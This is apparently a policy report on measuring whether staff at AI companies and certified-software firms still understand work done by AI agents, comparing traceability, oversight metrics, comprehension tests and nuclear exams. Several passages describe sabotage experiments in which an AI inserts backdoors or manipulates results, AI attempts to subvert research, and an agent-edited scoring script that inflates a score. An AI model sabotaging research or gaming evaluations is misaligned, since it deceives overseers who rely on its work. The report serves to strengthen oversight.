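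SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) sets out the development process meant to be the standard's core. The joint committee, which dates from 2019, opened a draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development that month. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page indicates that the working group expects to finish the supporting explanations in mid-2027.

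Companies have drafts to follow but no settled equivalent of DO-178C for learned systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports uncertainty in the United States about how to certify these systems.

### When AI writes the links

Traceability is tedious, and language models are an obvious way to speed it up. *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) explores using language models for certification documents and the links between those documents. At a conference in September 2026, EASA examined ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries. Ryan reports that one was Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements.

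AI could reduce the work of creating the links enough to make them practical for software that has never had them. If the links were correct, people changing unfamiliar code might get some of the benefit that Mäder and Egyed measured. The billing firm could ask an agent to link every part of its service to a pricing rule, and an engineer could use the links to find the code that splits a month between two plans.

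This convenience also makes the record weaker evidence of what people understand. An engineer has to read a requirement and its code, at least briefly, to link them by hand, but may accept 500 links from an agent without reading any of the requirements or code. If one agent writes the requirements, the code and the tests, the three can match because they share a mistake. Suppose the agent misreads the wheel warning's threshold as 300 feet. It could write a requirement for 300 feet, code that matches it, and tests at 200 and 400 feet that pass.

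Under EASA's approach, such a tool may not need formal approval, which aviation engineers call qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a company relies on the output for safety without that check, it should qualify the tool to a standard that fits the risk. This is sensible for safety, but qualification is evidence that the tool is reliable, not that anyone understands the software. A company that trusts a qualified tool to make its links has less reason to have anyone read them.

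### What a complete record proves

A complete record proves that the links exist and that a person or tool checked them. Suppose pilots complain that the wheel warning sounds too early, and the company asks an agent to lower the threshold from 500 feet to 300. The agent changes both software requirements, the code and the tests, then reruns everything. All the links are in place, and coverage is still 100%.

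But an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute takes about 43 seconds to reach the ground from 500 feet and 26 seconds from 300. If the wheels need 30 seconds to lower and lock, a warning at 300 feet comes too late. Whoever chose 500 feet presumably knew this. The traceability links connect that number to the system requirement, but they don't include the reasoning behind it unless someone also wrote that down.

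DO-178C also doesn't fully explain why meeting its own objectives should be enough. Holloway and Graydon looked for reasons in the document and its official supporting material, and found none for many of the objectives. The committee had tried to write a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but often disagreed about why.

Gaps in a traceability record are more informative than completeness. If nobody can link a block of code to a requirement, either nobody knows what the code is for or nobody has tried to find out. A complete record might correlate with better understanding on average, as authorship records seem to. To measure that correlation, researchers would have to test engineers on requirements with complete links and on requirements with incomplete ones.

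### What reviewers and authorities ask

Engineers who certify aircraft software could fairly object that the record shows only part of the process. At levels A and B, someone other than the author has to confirm that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. A careful reviewer would look up how long the wheels take, see that 300 feet doesn't leave enough time, and reject the change. Doing this well requires understanding the purpose as well as the code.

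The certifying authority can go further by questioning the engineers. An official can pick one requirement, ask an engineer to trace it to the code and the tests, and then ask why the threshold is 500 feet or what would happen if the height sensor failed. In effect, these questions test whether the engineer understands the system. EASA suggests similar questions for companies that want approval for AI, including "What should the system not be used for?"

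This is a good defence of certification, and it treats the questioning, rather than the links, as the evidence of understanding. The rigour of the questioning depends on who does it. Holloway and Graydon suggest that assessors differ in how much they demand, which may help explain why some companies report much more work than others to get approval. The FAA can also choose not to take part in the questioning. DO-178C lets a tool replace the independent reviewer if it does an equivalent check, so an independent check doesn't always mean that a second person has understood anything.

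The answers are also easy to lose. A review record may contain only the word "complies" and a signature, whether the reviewer calculated the descent time or glanced at the page. If the company also kept the question, the engineer's unaided answer and the engineer's name, a later reader could tell which the reviewer had done. Two years later, when that engineer may have left, the company could ask the same question of whoever is then responsible for the warning.

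## Which measures of understanding could an AI developer track?

An official who questions an engineer about one warning learns a lot about that engineer. But an AI company may merge thousands of changes a month, many of them written by agents, so it needs a measure it can repeat and compare over time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking what happens as AI takes over AI research and development (R&D), including several on whether people can still oversee the work.

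### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

In this framework, people oversee AI R&D to the extent that they understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by catching errors in an agent's work. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. *Oversight capacity* is the expertise, staff time and tools a company has for oversight. A company with plenty of capacity can still have a large gap if its experts spend their time on other work.

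The gap can widen even when nobody understands less. Suppose a research group runs 100 experiments a month that need checking, and its staff check 80. If agents raise the total to 300 and staff still check 80, the number unchecked rises from 20 to 220. The gap can also shrink if agents make fewer mistakes or software does some of the checking.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; the same compared with people and with people using AI; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency |
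| Staff surveys | Views on AI use and productivity; AI use in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of R&D spending; what AI may do without approval |

None of the 14 metrics tests whether staff can explain, predict or repair anything. Understanding is half of the definition of oversight, but the metrics only cover things that support understanding or should result from it. A practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledges the same limitation in metrics for cognitive debt, saying they "measure the infrastructure for understanding".

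### The metrics closest to understanding

To measure *researcher time allocation*, a company would install software that uses AI to sort what is on each researcher's screen into activities, such as designing experiments, prompting an agent or reviewing its output. If reviewing fell from 20% of researchers' time to 5% while output grew, people would almost certainly be reading less of each change. A steady 20% would be less informative, because someone who spends an hour on a change may be studying it carefully or may be confused. Chan and colleagues add that the software can't record how hard people are thinking, or any thinking they do away from the screen.

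Staff would fill in a survey on *AI use in high-stakes decisions* when they approve a large training run, divide computing power between teams or release a model. They would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted with little change, and how they oversaw it. Staff may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. Even honest answers don't show whether staff understood the AI's recommendations, since a director who adopts one unchanged may have understood it fully. To check this, the company could also ask a director who approves a training run which early result would make them stop it.

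*Oversight effectiveness retrospectives* look back at random samples of AI-generated work, including code, data analyses and logs of training runs. The company records who or what reviewed each item, what defects came to light, how serious they were and when someone found them. The timing matters, because defects that got past review are hard to interpret alone:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
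|---|---|---|
| Known defects in 200 changes | 40 | 80 |
| Caught in review | 28 | 56 |
| Found after review | 12 | 24 |
| Share caught in review | 70% | 70% |

The reviewers caught the same share of defects in the second quarter as before. Twice as many got past them only because the agents made twice as many. This calculation leaves out defects nobody has found yet, and there will be more of those if reviewers and later users tend to miss the same kinds.

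*Headcount* is the number of researchers, by team and seniority, along with a rough measure of how their performance varies, such as salaries or computing budgets. Fewer researchers means fewer people who could understand the work. But Chan and colleagues expect that headcount could stay high, or even rise, until automation is nearly complete, because the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. Headcount also doesn't distinguish researchers who know the code well from those who have stopped reading it.

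The sabotage experiments in the first group could become a test of people. In these experiments, an AI follows instructions to insert a backdoor or manipulate a result, and the score is the share of attempts that the company's oversight catches. If the company switched off its automated monitors in some trials, it would learn what share its reviewers catch by themselves.

### What developers publish

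The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the same subject in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the resulting indicators into broad AI capabilities, benchmarks of AI R&D skills, and signs from inside AI companies. This last group reflects real use but tends to come late. For instance, a company may sideline its engineers well before its hiring changes.

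Toner and colleagues mark the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies give to AI as especially valuable to track, and suggest counting how often people review or intervene. They also mark researchers' impressions as valuable and easy to collect. But METR (2026) found that a staff survey cited in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. The workshop report names people's declining ability to understand and control AI R&D as a main risk of automation, but its admittedly incomplete list of indicators doesn't include a test of understanding.

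Developers' figures don't include a measure of understanding either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. These figures show how much of the agents' work people look at, but not whether they understand it.

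OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention is some evidence of understanding, since a person usually has to notice that something is going wrong before stepping in. But fewer interventions could mean that the agents improved or that people stopped paying attention. A November 2026 post with the same title covers how researchers allocate their time and what they think of using AI, which are close to two of Chan and colleagues' metrics.

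Outsiders also have trouble checking such figures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. A comprehension score would reveal less about a company's methods, so it should be easier to publish, although a low score would be embarrassing.

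### A quarterly test

An AI developer could scale up the billing firm's monthly check, in which engineers answer questions about randomly drawn changes with the code open but without notice or AI help:

1. At the end of each quarter, draw changes at random from everything the company merged, including training settings and data analyses as well as code.
2. Find the person responsible for each change. If that person has left, ask whoever is responsible now.
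3. Ask them to predict behaviour, explain a design choice and find a planted fault.
4. Have people grade the explanations without knowing who wrote them, in which quarter, or whether AI wrote the change.
5. Repeat the test every quarter with new changes and the same rules.

Suppose an agent changed the script that scores a model's answers. The old script counted a question as wrong if the model ran out of time, and the new one leaves that question out of the score.

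| Task | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | A model gets 120 questions right and 60 wrong, and runs out of time on 20. What is its score? | 67% (120/180), up from 60% |
| Explain | Why leave these questions out, and what is the drawback? | Most time-outs came from server failures, but slow models will now look better than they are |
| Find a fault | Something is wrong in this copy. What is it? | It counts a question twice if the model had to retry it |

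Someone who can't answer the second question might announce a seven-point improvement that came from the script.

The test should cover several kinds of work, with a separate score for each. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. People probably still know the inference code, because they have to write or correct so much of it themselves. They may know far less about the checks on training runs, where the agents usually succeed, and a single average could hide the difference.

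Tavantzis and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, in which an agent quizzes developers about each change and blocks the change until they can explain it. This may well make people read more. But the pass rate would be a poor indicator of understanding, because everyone has to pass before merging. The company would have to record people's first answers instead, and stop them from getting those answers from another AI.

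### How many answers the company needs

Suppose people answer 80% of the questions correctly, and the company wants to notice if this falls to 70%. With the usual standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% risk of seeing a difference that is only chance, the number of answers it needs in each quarter is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula assumes that every answer is independent, as if 290 people answered one question each. In practice, some people know their code better than others, so a person's answers tend to be alike. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2 and each person gives ten, the company has to multiply by:

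1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

It then needs about 810 answers, from 81 people. Other designs need fewer:

| Design | Answers per quarter | People |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each | 290 | 290 |
| Three answers each, new people every quarter | 410 | 135 |
| Ten answers each, new people every quarter | 810 | 81 |
| Ten answers each, same people every quarter | 230 | 23 |

The last design needs only 23 people if understanding falls about equally for everyone, because comparing each person with their own earlier results cancels out differences between people. But those 23 people would also learn to expect the test and might study for it, while their colleagues read less and less.

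The company should compare each quarter's scores with the first quarter's as well as the previous quarter's, because comparing only consecutive quarters could miss a slow decline. If scores fell by two points a quarter, no single drop would be likely to cause concern, but after five quarters scores would be ten points lower.

The 810 answers would take about 310 hours of staff time. This assumes that each question takes ten minutes to prepare and ten to answer, or 270 hours in total, and that two people each spend five minutes grading each of the roughly 240 explanations, which adds 40 hours. The other answers don't need graders, because running the code shows whether a prediction was right, and whoever plants a fault knows where it is. The total is about six-tenths of one full-time job, or 0.06% of the working time of 1,000 researchers. A start-up with 30 engineers couldn't run this version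 and would do better to test each critical component and act on individual failures.

### Letting AI write and grade the questions

Ten minutes per question is realistic only if AI writes the first drafts. Martin-Lopez and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their AI-written questions, so a company that needs 810 should have AI draft about 900 and have people check them.

The larger danger is that the answer key is wrong. If the agent that wrote the scoring script also writes the questions, it may repeat its own misunderstanding in the answers, and an engineer who spotted the mistake would lose a point. A different model should write the questions, and the company should run the code to check every predicted result.

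AI could also grade the explanations, but it might favour answers that sound like its own summary of the change, so people should grade a random sample without seeing the AI's marks. The company should mix some of last year's answers into each batch. If those answers get higher marks the second time, the grading has become more lenient.

### Protecting the people who take the test

Chan and colleagues warn that time-tracking software could raise privacy concerns among employees, and a test of what people know may worry them more. Scores on a ten-question test are also too noisy for judging individuals. Someone who can answer 80% of such questions still has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. If all 81 people were at that level, about ten of them would score that low by chance.

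A small group outside the management line could keep the names and publish only totals. Each person should see their own answers, since they may want to reread the code they got wrong.

Skipped tests can bias the score. Suppose a quarter of the people selected say they are too busy, and the rest answer 80% of the questions correctly. If those who skipped would have scored 50%, the true figure is 72.5%. The reported score is then 7.5 points too high, enough to hide most of a ten-point fall. The company should publish the participation rate next to the score.

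### Comparing the candidates

The table rates each measure by how well it shows what staff understand. The ratings are rough judgements, because no study has compared all these measures on the same people.

| Measure | Validity | Cost | Speed of warning | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly test of sampled changes | High | About 310 hours a quarter | One quarter | Hard without notice |
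| Tested coverage of components | High | An hour or more per component | One quarter | Hard without notice |
| Reconstitution drills | High, for few components | Hours or days per drill | Slow, as drills are rare | Hard |
| Defects that passed review | Moderate | High | Slow, often after harm | Moderate: call fewer things defects |
| Researcher time allocation | Low to moderate | Moderate | Fast | Easy: leave a change open on screen |
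| Self-ratings | Low, better after explaining | Very low | Fast | Very easy |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low | Low | Fast | Easy: understate the AI's role |
| Truck factor | Low for agents' code | Very low | Slow | Easy: spread the commits |
| Traceability links | Low | High by hand, low with AI | Slow | Easy: let an agent write them |
| Headcount | Low | Very low | Slow | Moderate: change job titles |
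| AI-written share | Very low | Very low | Fast | Easy: change the counting rule |
| Code complexity scores | Very low | Very low | Fast | Easy: split up functions |

The measures that are quick and easy to collect are all weak evidence of what people understand, so a developer would need a combination of measures. It could use the AI-written share and review times to choose where to test more heavily, the quarterly test to track understanding over time, and drills for the few systems that people must be able to repair alone.

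### Is the test worth the time?

Some of the people best able to write and grade the questions would be safety researchers, whose time is scarce. The 310 hours also exclude any time staff spend preparing. Preparation is partly a benefit, since an engineer who rereads the scoring script in case there is a test will understand it better. But if scores stayed near 80% for two years, the company could reasonably run the test half as often.

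The company also can't tell from a poor score what to do. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) points out that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. The company could use its own test to find out. For example, it could have a random half of its teams merge smaller changes, then compare their scores with the other half's.

A deeper objection is that people may not need this much detail, just as few programmers need to know how their compiler works. Chan and colleagues add that AI agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. If AI overseers use those logs well, the oversight gap could shrink even as comprehension scores fall.

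That may be right, and a developer could use the sabotage experiments to check. If automated oversight kept catching 95% of planted sabotage while staff scores fell from 80% to 60%, the fall in scores would matter less. If both fell, the company would be losing its staff's understanding along with the automated oversight meant to substitute for it. OpenAI warned in its September post that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, so a developer shouldn't assume that automated oversight will keep working.

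Someone also has to understand the AI systems that do the checking. As AI takes over more of this work, questions that test understanding should shift from what a scoring script does to which kinds of sabotage an AI monitor would miss. If a company kept asking only about individual lines of code, it would eventually be measuring a skill its staff no longer use.

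## Could regulators rely on measures of understanding?

The US nuclear regulator already requires anyone who operates a reactor's controls to keep passing exams that test whether they understand the plant. The rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a written exam in each training programme lasting up to 24 months. It also requires a yearly operating test, in which operators demonstrate that they understand the necessary actions and can perform them.

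### How the nuclear exams work

The written exam samples from a fixed list of subjects, such as cooling systems and emergency procedures. In the operating test, operators carry out short tasks and work as a crew in a simulator that copies their control room. Examiners stage a failure and watch what the crew does. They could, for example, recreate the start of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators believed it had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. A crew that repeated this mistake would fail a *critical task*, an action that safety depends on. In 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its guidance on critical tasks and on grading mistakes, according to its *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021).

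Nuclear plants can write the exams for their new operators. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the NRC judges these drafts by the same criteria it uses to write its own exams. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) explains how reviewers mark each item. In one example, reviewers find 4 of 15 short tasks and 3 of 33 simulator events unsatisfactory, or 14.6% of the combined total. To prevent leaks, people who have seen an exam in advance sign a security agreement and may not train the candidates.

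Nuclear plants also write and run the recurring exams for their operators. A newer set of reactor rules in the eCFR lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review these exams and send someone to observe them. Operators who fail must stop performing licensed duties, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

Most operators pass, which proves little by itself because plants train them for the exams. Failures are more informative, and if more than about a fifth of a plant's crews or operators fail, NRC inspectors treat it as a problem with the plant and not just with a few individuals. Serious accidents are so rare that it would be very hard to check whether plants with higher scores have fewer of them.

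### Why a codebase is harder to examine

A reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades, so its owners can build up a stock of reviewed questions whose answers usually stay correct. At an AI company, an agent might rewrite the relevant code before the reviewers finish checking a question. The company would need new questions for every test, and nobody would know whether they were as hard as the last set.

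One advantage of software is that a test copy of a program can behave almost exactly like the original, so a company can have an up-to-date simulator without building one. Some parts of the software also change slowly, or ought to, such as the controls for shutting agents down. A regulator could examine the staff responsible for those parts much as the NRC examines reactor crews. For everything else, the NRC's exam procedure is a better model than its questions. The company writes the test, an outsider checks the draft and can watch the exam, and people who have seen the questions don't coach those who will answer them.

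### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, comes closest to a legal requirement for understanding. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applicants. Providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to interpret its output, stay aware that they might trust it too much, and override or stop it.

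This is mainly a duty to make understanding possible. A provider could meet it with clear instructions and a good display, even if no loan officer ever read the instructions. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but doesn't specify how to check their competence. A regulator could reasonably ask a bank for evidence, and forward and counterfactual simulation would provide some. For example, a loan officer could predict whether the system would still refuse an applicant if they had been in the same job five years longer.

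Article 14 wouldn't help much with understanding inside an AI company. It protects people affected by a system in use, and an agent that writes a company's training code doesn't become high-risk just because the code is important. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment now in force also delays Article 14's duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment. High-risk AI built into products has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

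### What California and the White House ask for

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

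The law doesn't mention whether staff understand what they oversee, and California couldn't fine a company under it just because its engineers failed a comprehension test. But a company that promised such tests in its framework would have to carry them out. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it didn't, or if it made a materially false statement about the results. This gives the state some power over companies that volunteer to measure understanding, which may discourage them from volunteering.

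Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for technical safety controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

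The accord creates no legal duties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The accord also doesn't cover staff understanding. The January standards still could, since a monitoring system that nobody can repair is a weak control. A company might promise that at least two people can diagnose a fault in each monitor without AI help, and an auditor could plant a fault to test whether they can.

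### Who could run the tests

A government agency would struggle to write good questions about a company's private code. Outside evaluators who already work inside the companies are better placed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR would get access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six people moved in and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether a finding depends on it.

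Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That would be less reassuring if the company's staff no longer understood them. METR's recent work at Anthropic measured how much AI is speeding up research, and a comprehension test would be a modest addition. The team held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Questioning a sample of 81 people, as in the quarterly test for developers, would take far more time than those interviews, so the evaluators might draw the sample and let the company's experts draft the questions.

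They would also need a firm agreement on scope. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have covered how Anthropic divides computing power between safety and other work.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines the rules on discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, and how long assessors must wait before publishing. One of the four, Transluce, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations for six weeks. Another sent six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that its team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

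Apollo soon used that freedom. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, an assessor who tests understanding should get the full list of components in writing before starting. Otherwise a company could offer only the components its staff know best.

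### What happens when scores carry penalties

A test that accurately measures understanding may stop doing so once a regulator can delay a product because of the result, since developers will then try to raise the score whether or not understanding improves. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law.

The US Air Force gave its nuclear missile launch officers monthly tests of their knowledge, with a pass mark of 90%. Commanders also used the scores to help decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%. In early 2014 the Air Force discovered that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers, and it eventually implicated about 90 of them, close to half of the base's launch crew. When it retested its launch officers, about 95% passed. So most of them apparently knew the material, but the original scores couldn't identify those who didn't. The Air Force then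 made the monthly tests pass-or-fail.

An AI company could raise its score without outright cheating:

- **Coaching.** Suppose staff can answer 70% of questions, and managers prepare them for a third of the test. They will get that third right and 70% of the rest, for a score of 80%.
- **Choosing who takes the test.** A manager can send the weakest engineers to a conference that week, or put the best-informed engineer's name on every important change.
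- **Shrinking the list.** Suppose two people can explain 30 of a company's 40 critical components, or 75%. If it decides that seven of the other ten aren't critical after all, coverage rises to 30 out of 33, or 91%.

The quarterly test's random draws, lack of notice and new questions would counter coaching and hand-picking if an outsider did the drawing. The company should have to give a reason whenever it removes a component from the critical list, and report coverage under both the old and new lists. Managers shouldn't see individual scores, because people's fear for their careers drove the cheating at Malmstrom.

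Evaluators can also run a small second test with different questions and no consequences tied to the results. If the official score rises by ten points while the second stays flat, people have probably learned how to do well on the official test without understanding the system any better. This check works only as long as nobody attaches consequences to the second test.

### The case for and against a public threshold

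A regulator might require every developer to score at least 75% on a measure of understanding before releasing a model. The rule would be easy to explain, and the public could see which developers met it. It would also protect a careful company from competitors that save money by letting their understanding decline.

Chance alone would make the rule unfair. With 810 answers from 81 people, a company whose staff can really answer 78% of the questions has an 11% chance of scoring below 75% in any quarter. If each quarter's test uses new people, the company has a 37% chance of failing at least once a year. A company whose staff can really answer only 72% has about a 13% chance of passing each test. A much larger test would reduce these errors, but the questions could still be harder at one company than at another, and a company could pass by writing easier ones.

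Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research shows how awkward a threshold can be. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a confidential version of its report, where it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This isn't evidence of bad faith, but readers who learned only which side of 2 the company had chosen would have missed most of the uncertainty.

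### Reporting in confidence

A company could instead send its results to a regulator privately. It would have less reason to inflate them, and it could include details that make them useful but might help an attacker if published, such as which monitoring system nobody could repair. In California, companies could include these results in the summaries that SB 53 requires. The White House's AI task force has told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but these don't include poor test results.

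If companies reported confidentially, the public would have to trust that somebody reads the reports and acts on them, and companies may resist even private disclosure. After Anthropic declined to give a British parliamentary committee METR's unredacted report, the committee's chair, Byrne, asked again to see it, this time in confidence, by 11 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argues that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish material but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee.

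### Deciding where to inspect

A poor result could also prompt a closer look without counting as a violation. Evaluators might visit if a company's score fell ten points below its first-year average, if a fifth of the selected staff skipped the test, or if nobody could repair a critical monitor in a drill. They would sample more changes themselves, question the people responsible and find out what had gone wrong.

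This use requires the least of the measure. Evaluators compare each company with its own past, so the questions need not be equally hard across companies, though each company's questions must stay about as hard from one quarter to the next. A false alarm leads to a visit instead of a delayed release. The NRC does something similar when it scrutinizes a plant with many failures more closely. The main weakness is that a company whose staff understood little from the start could keep scoring badly without ever triggering a visit, so evaluators would also need to inspect some companies at random. They would need a right to enter, and since neither SB 53 nor the accord gives regulators the power to make routine inspections of this kind, for now that right would have to come from the auditors' contracts.

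### The case for leaving it alone

Regulators may do better not to use these measures officially yet. No study has shown that AI companies whose staff score higher have fewer serious failures, and officials who see a respectable score could ask fewer hard questions. If regulators want to know whether a company can catch a misbehaving agent, sabotage experiments like those Chan and colleagues propose would test that more directly.

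These are good reasons not to make a release depend on a score. They are less convincing against a small, confidential trial, because regulators need to collect scores to find out whether they predict failures. Planted sabotage tests the oversight a company has today, with its AI monitors running, but it doesn't show whether anyone could take over if the company stopped trusting those monitors. To test that, a regulator would want a drill on the monitors and shutdown controls themselves. The auditors due by 31 December could ask for one without a new law.
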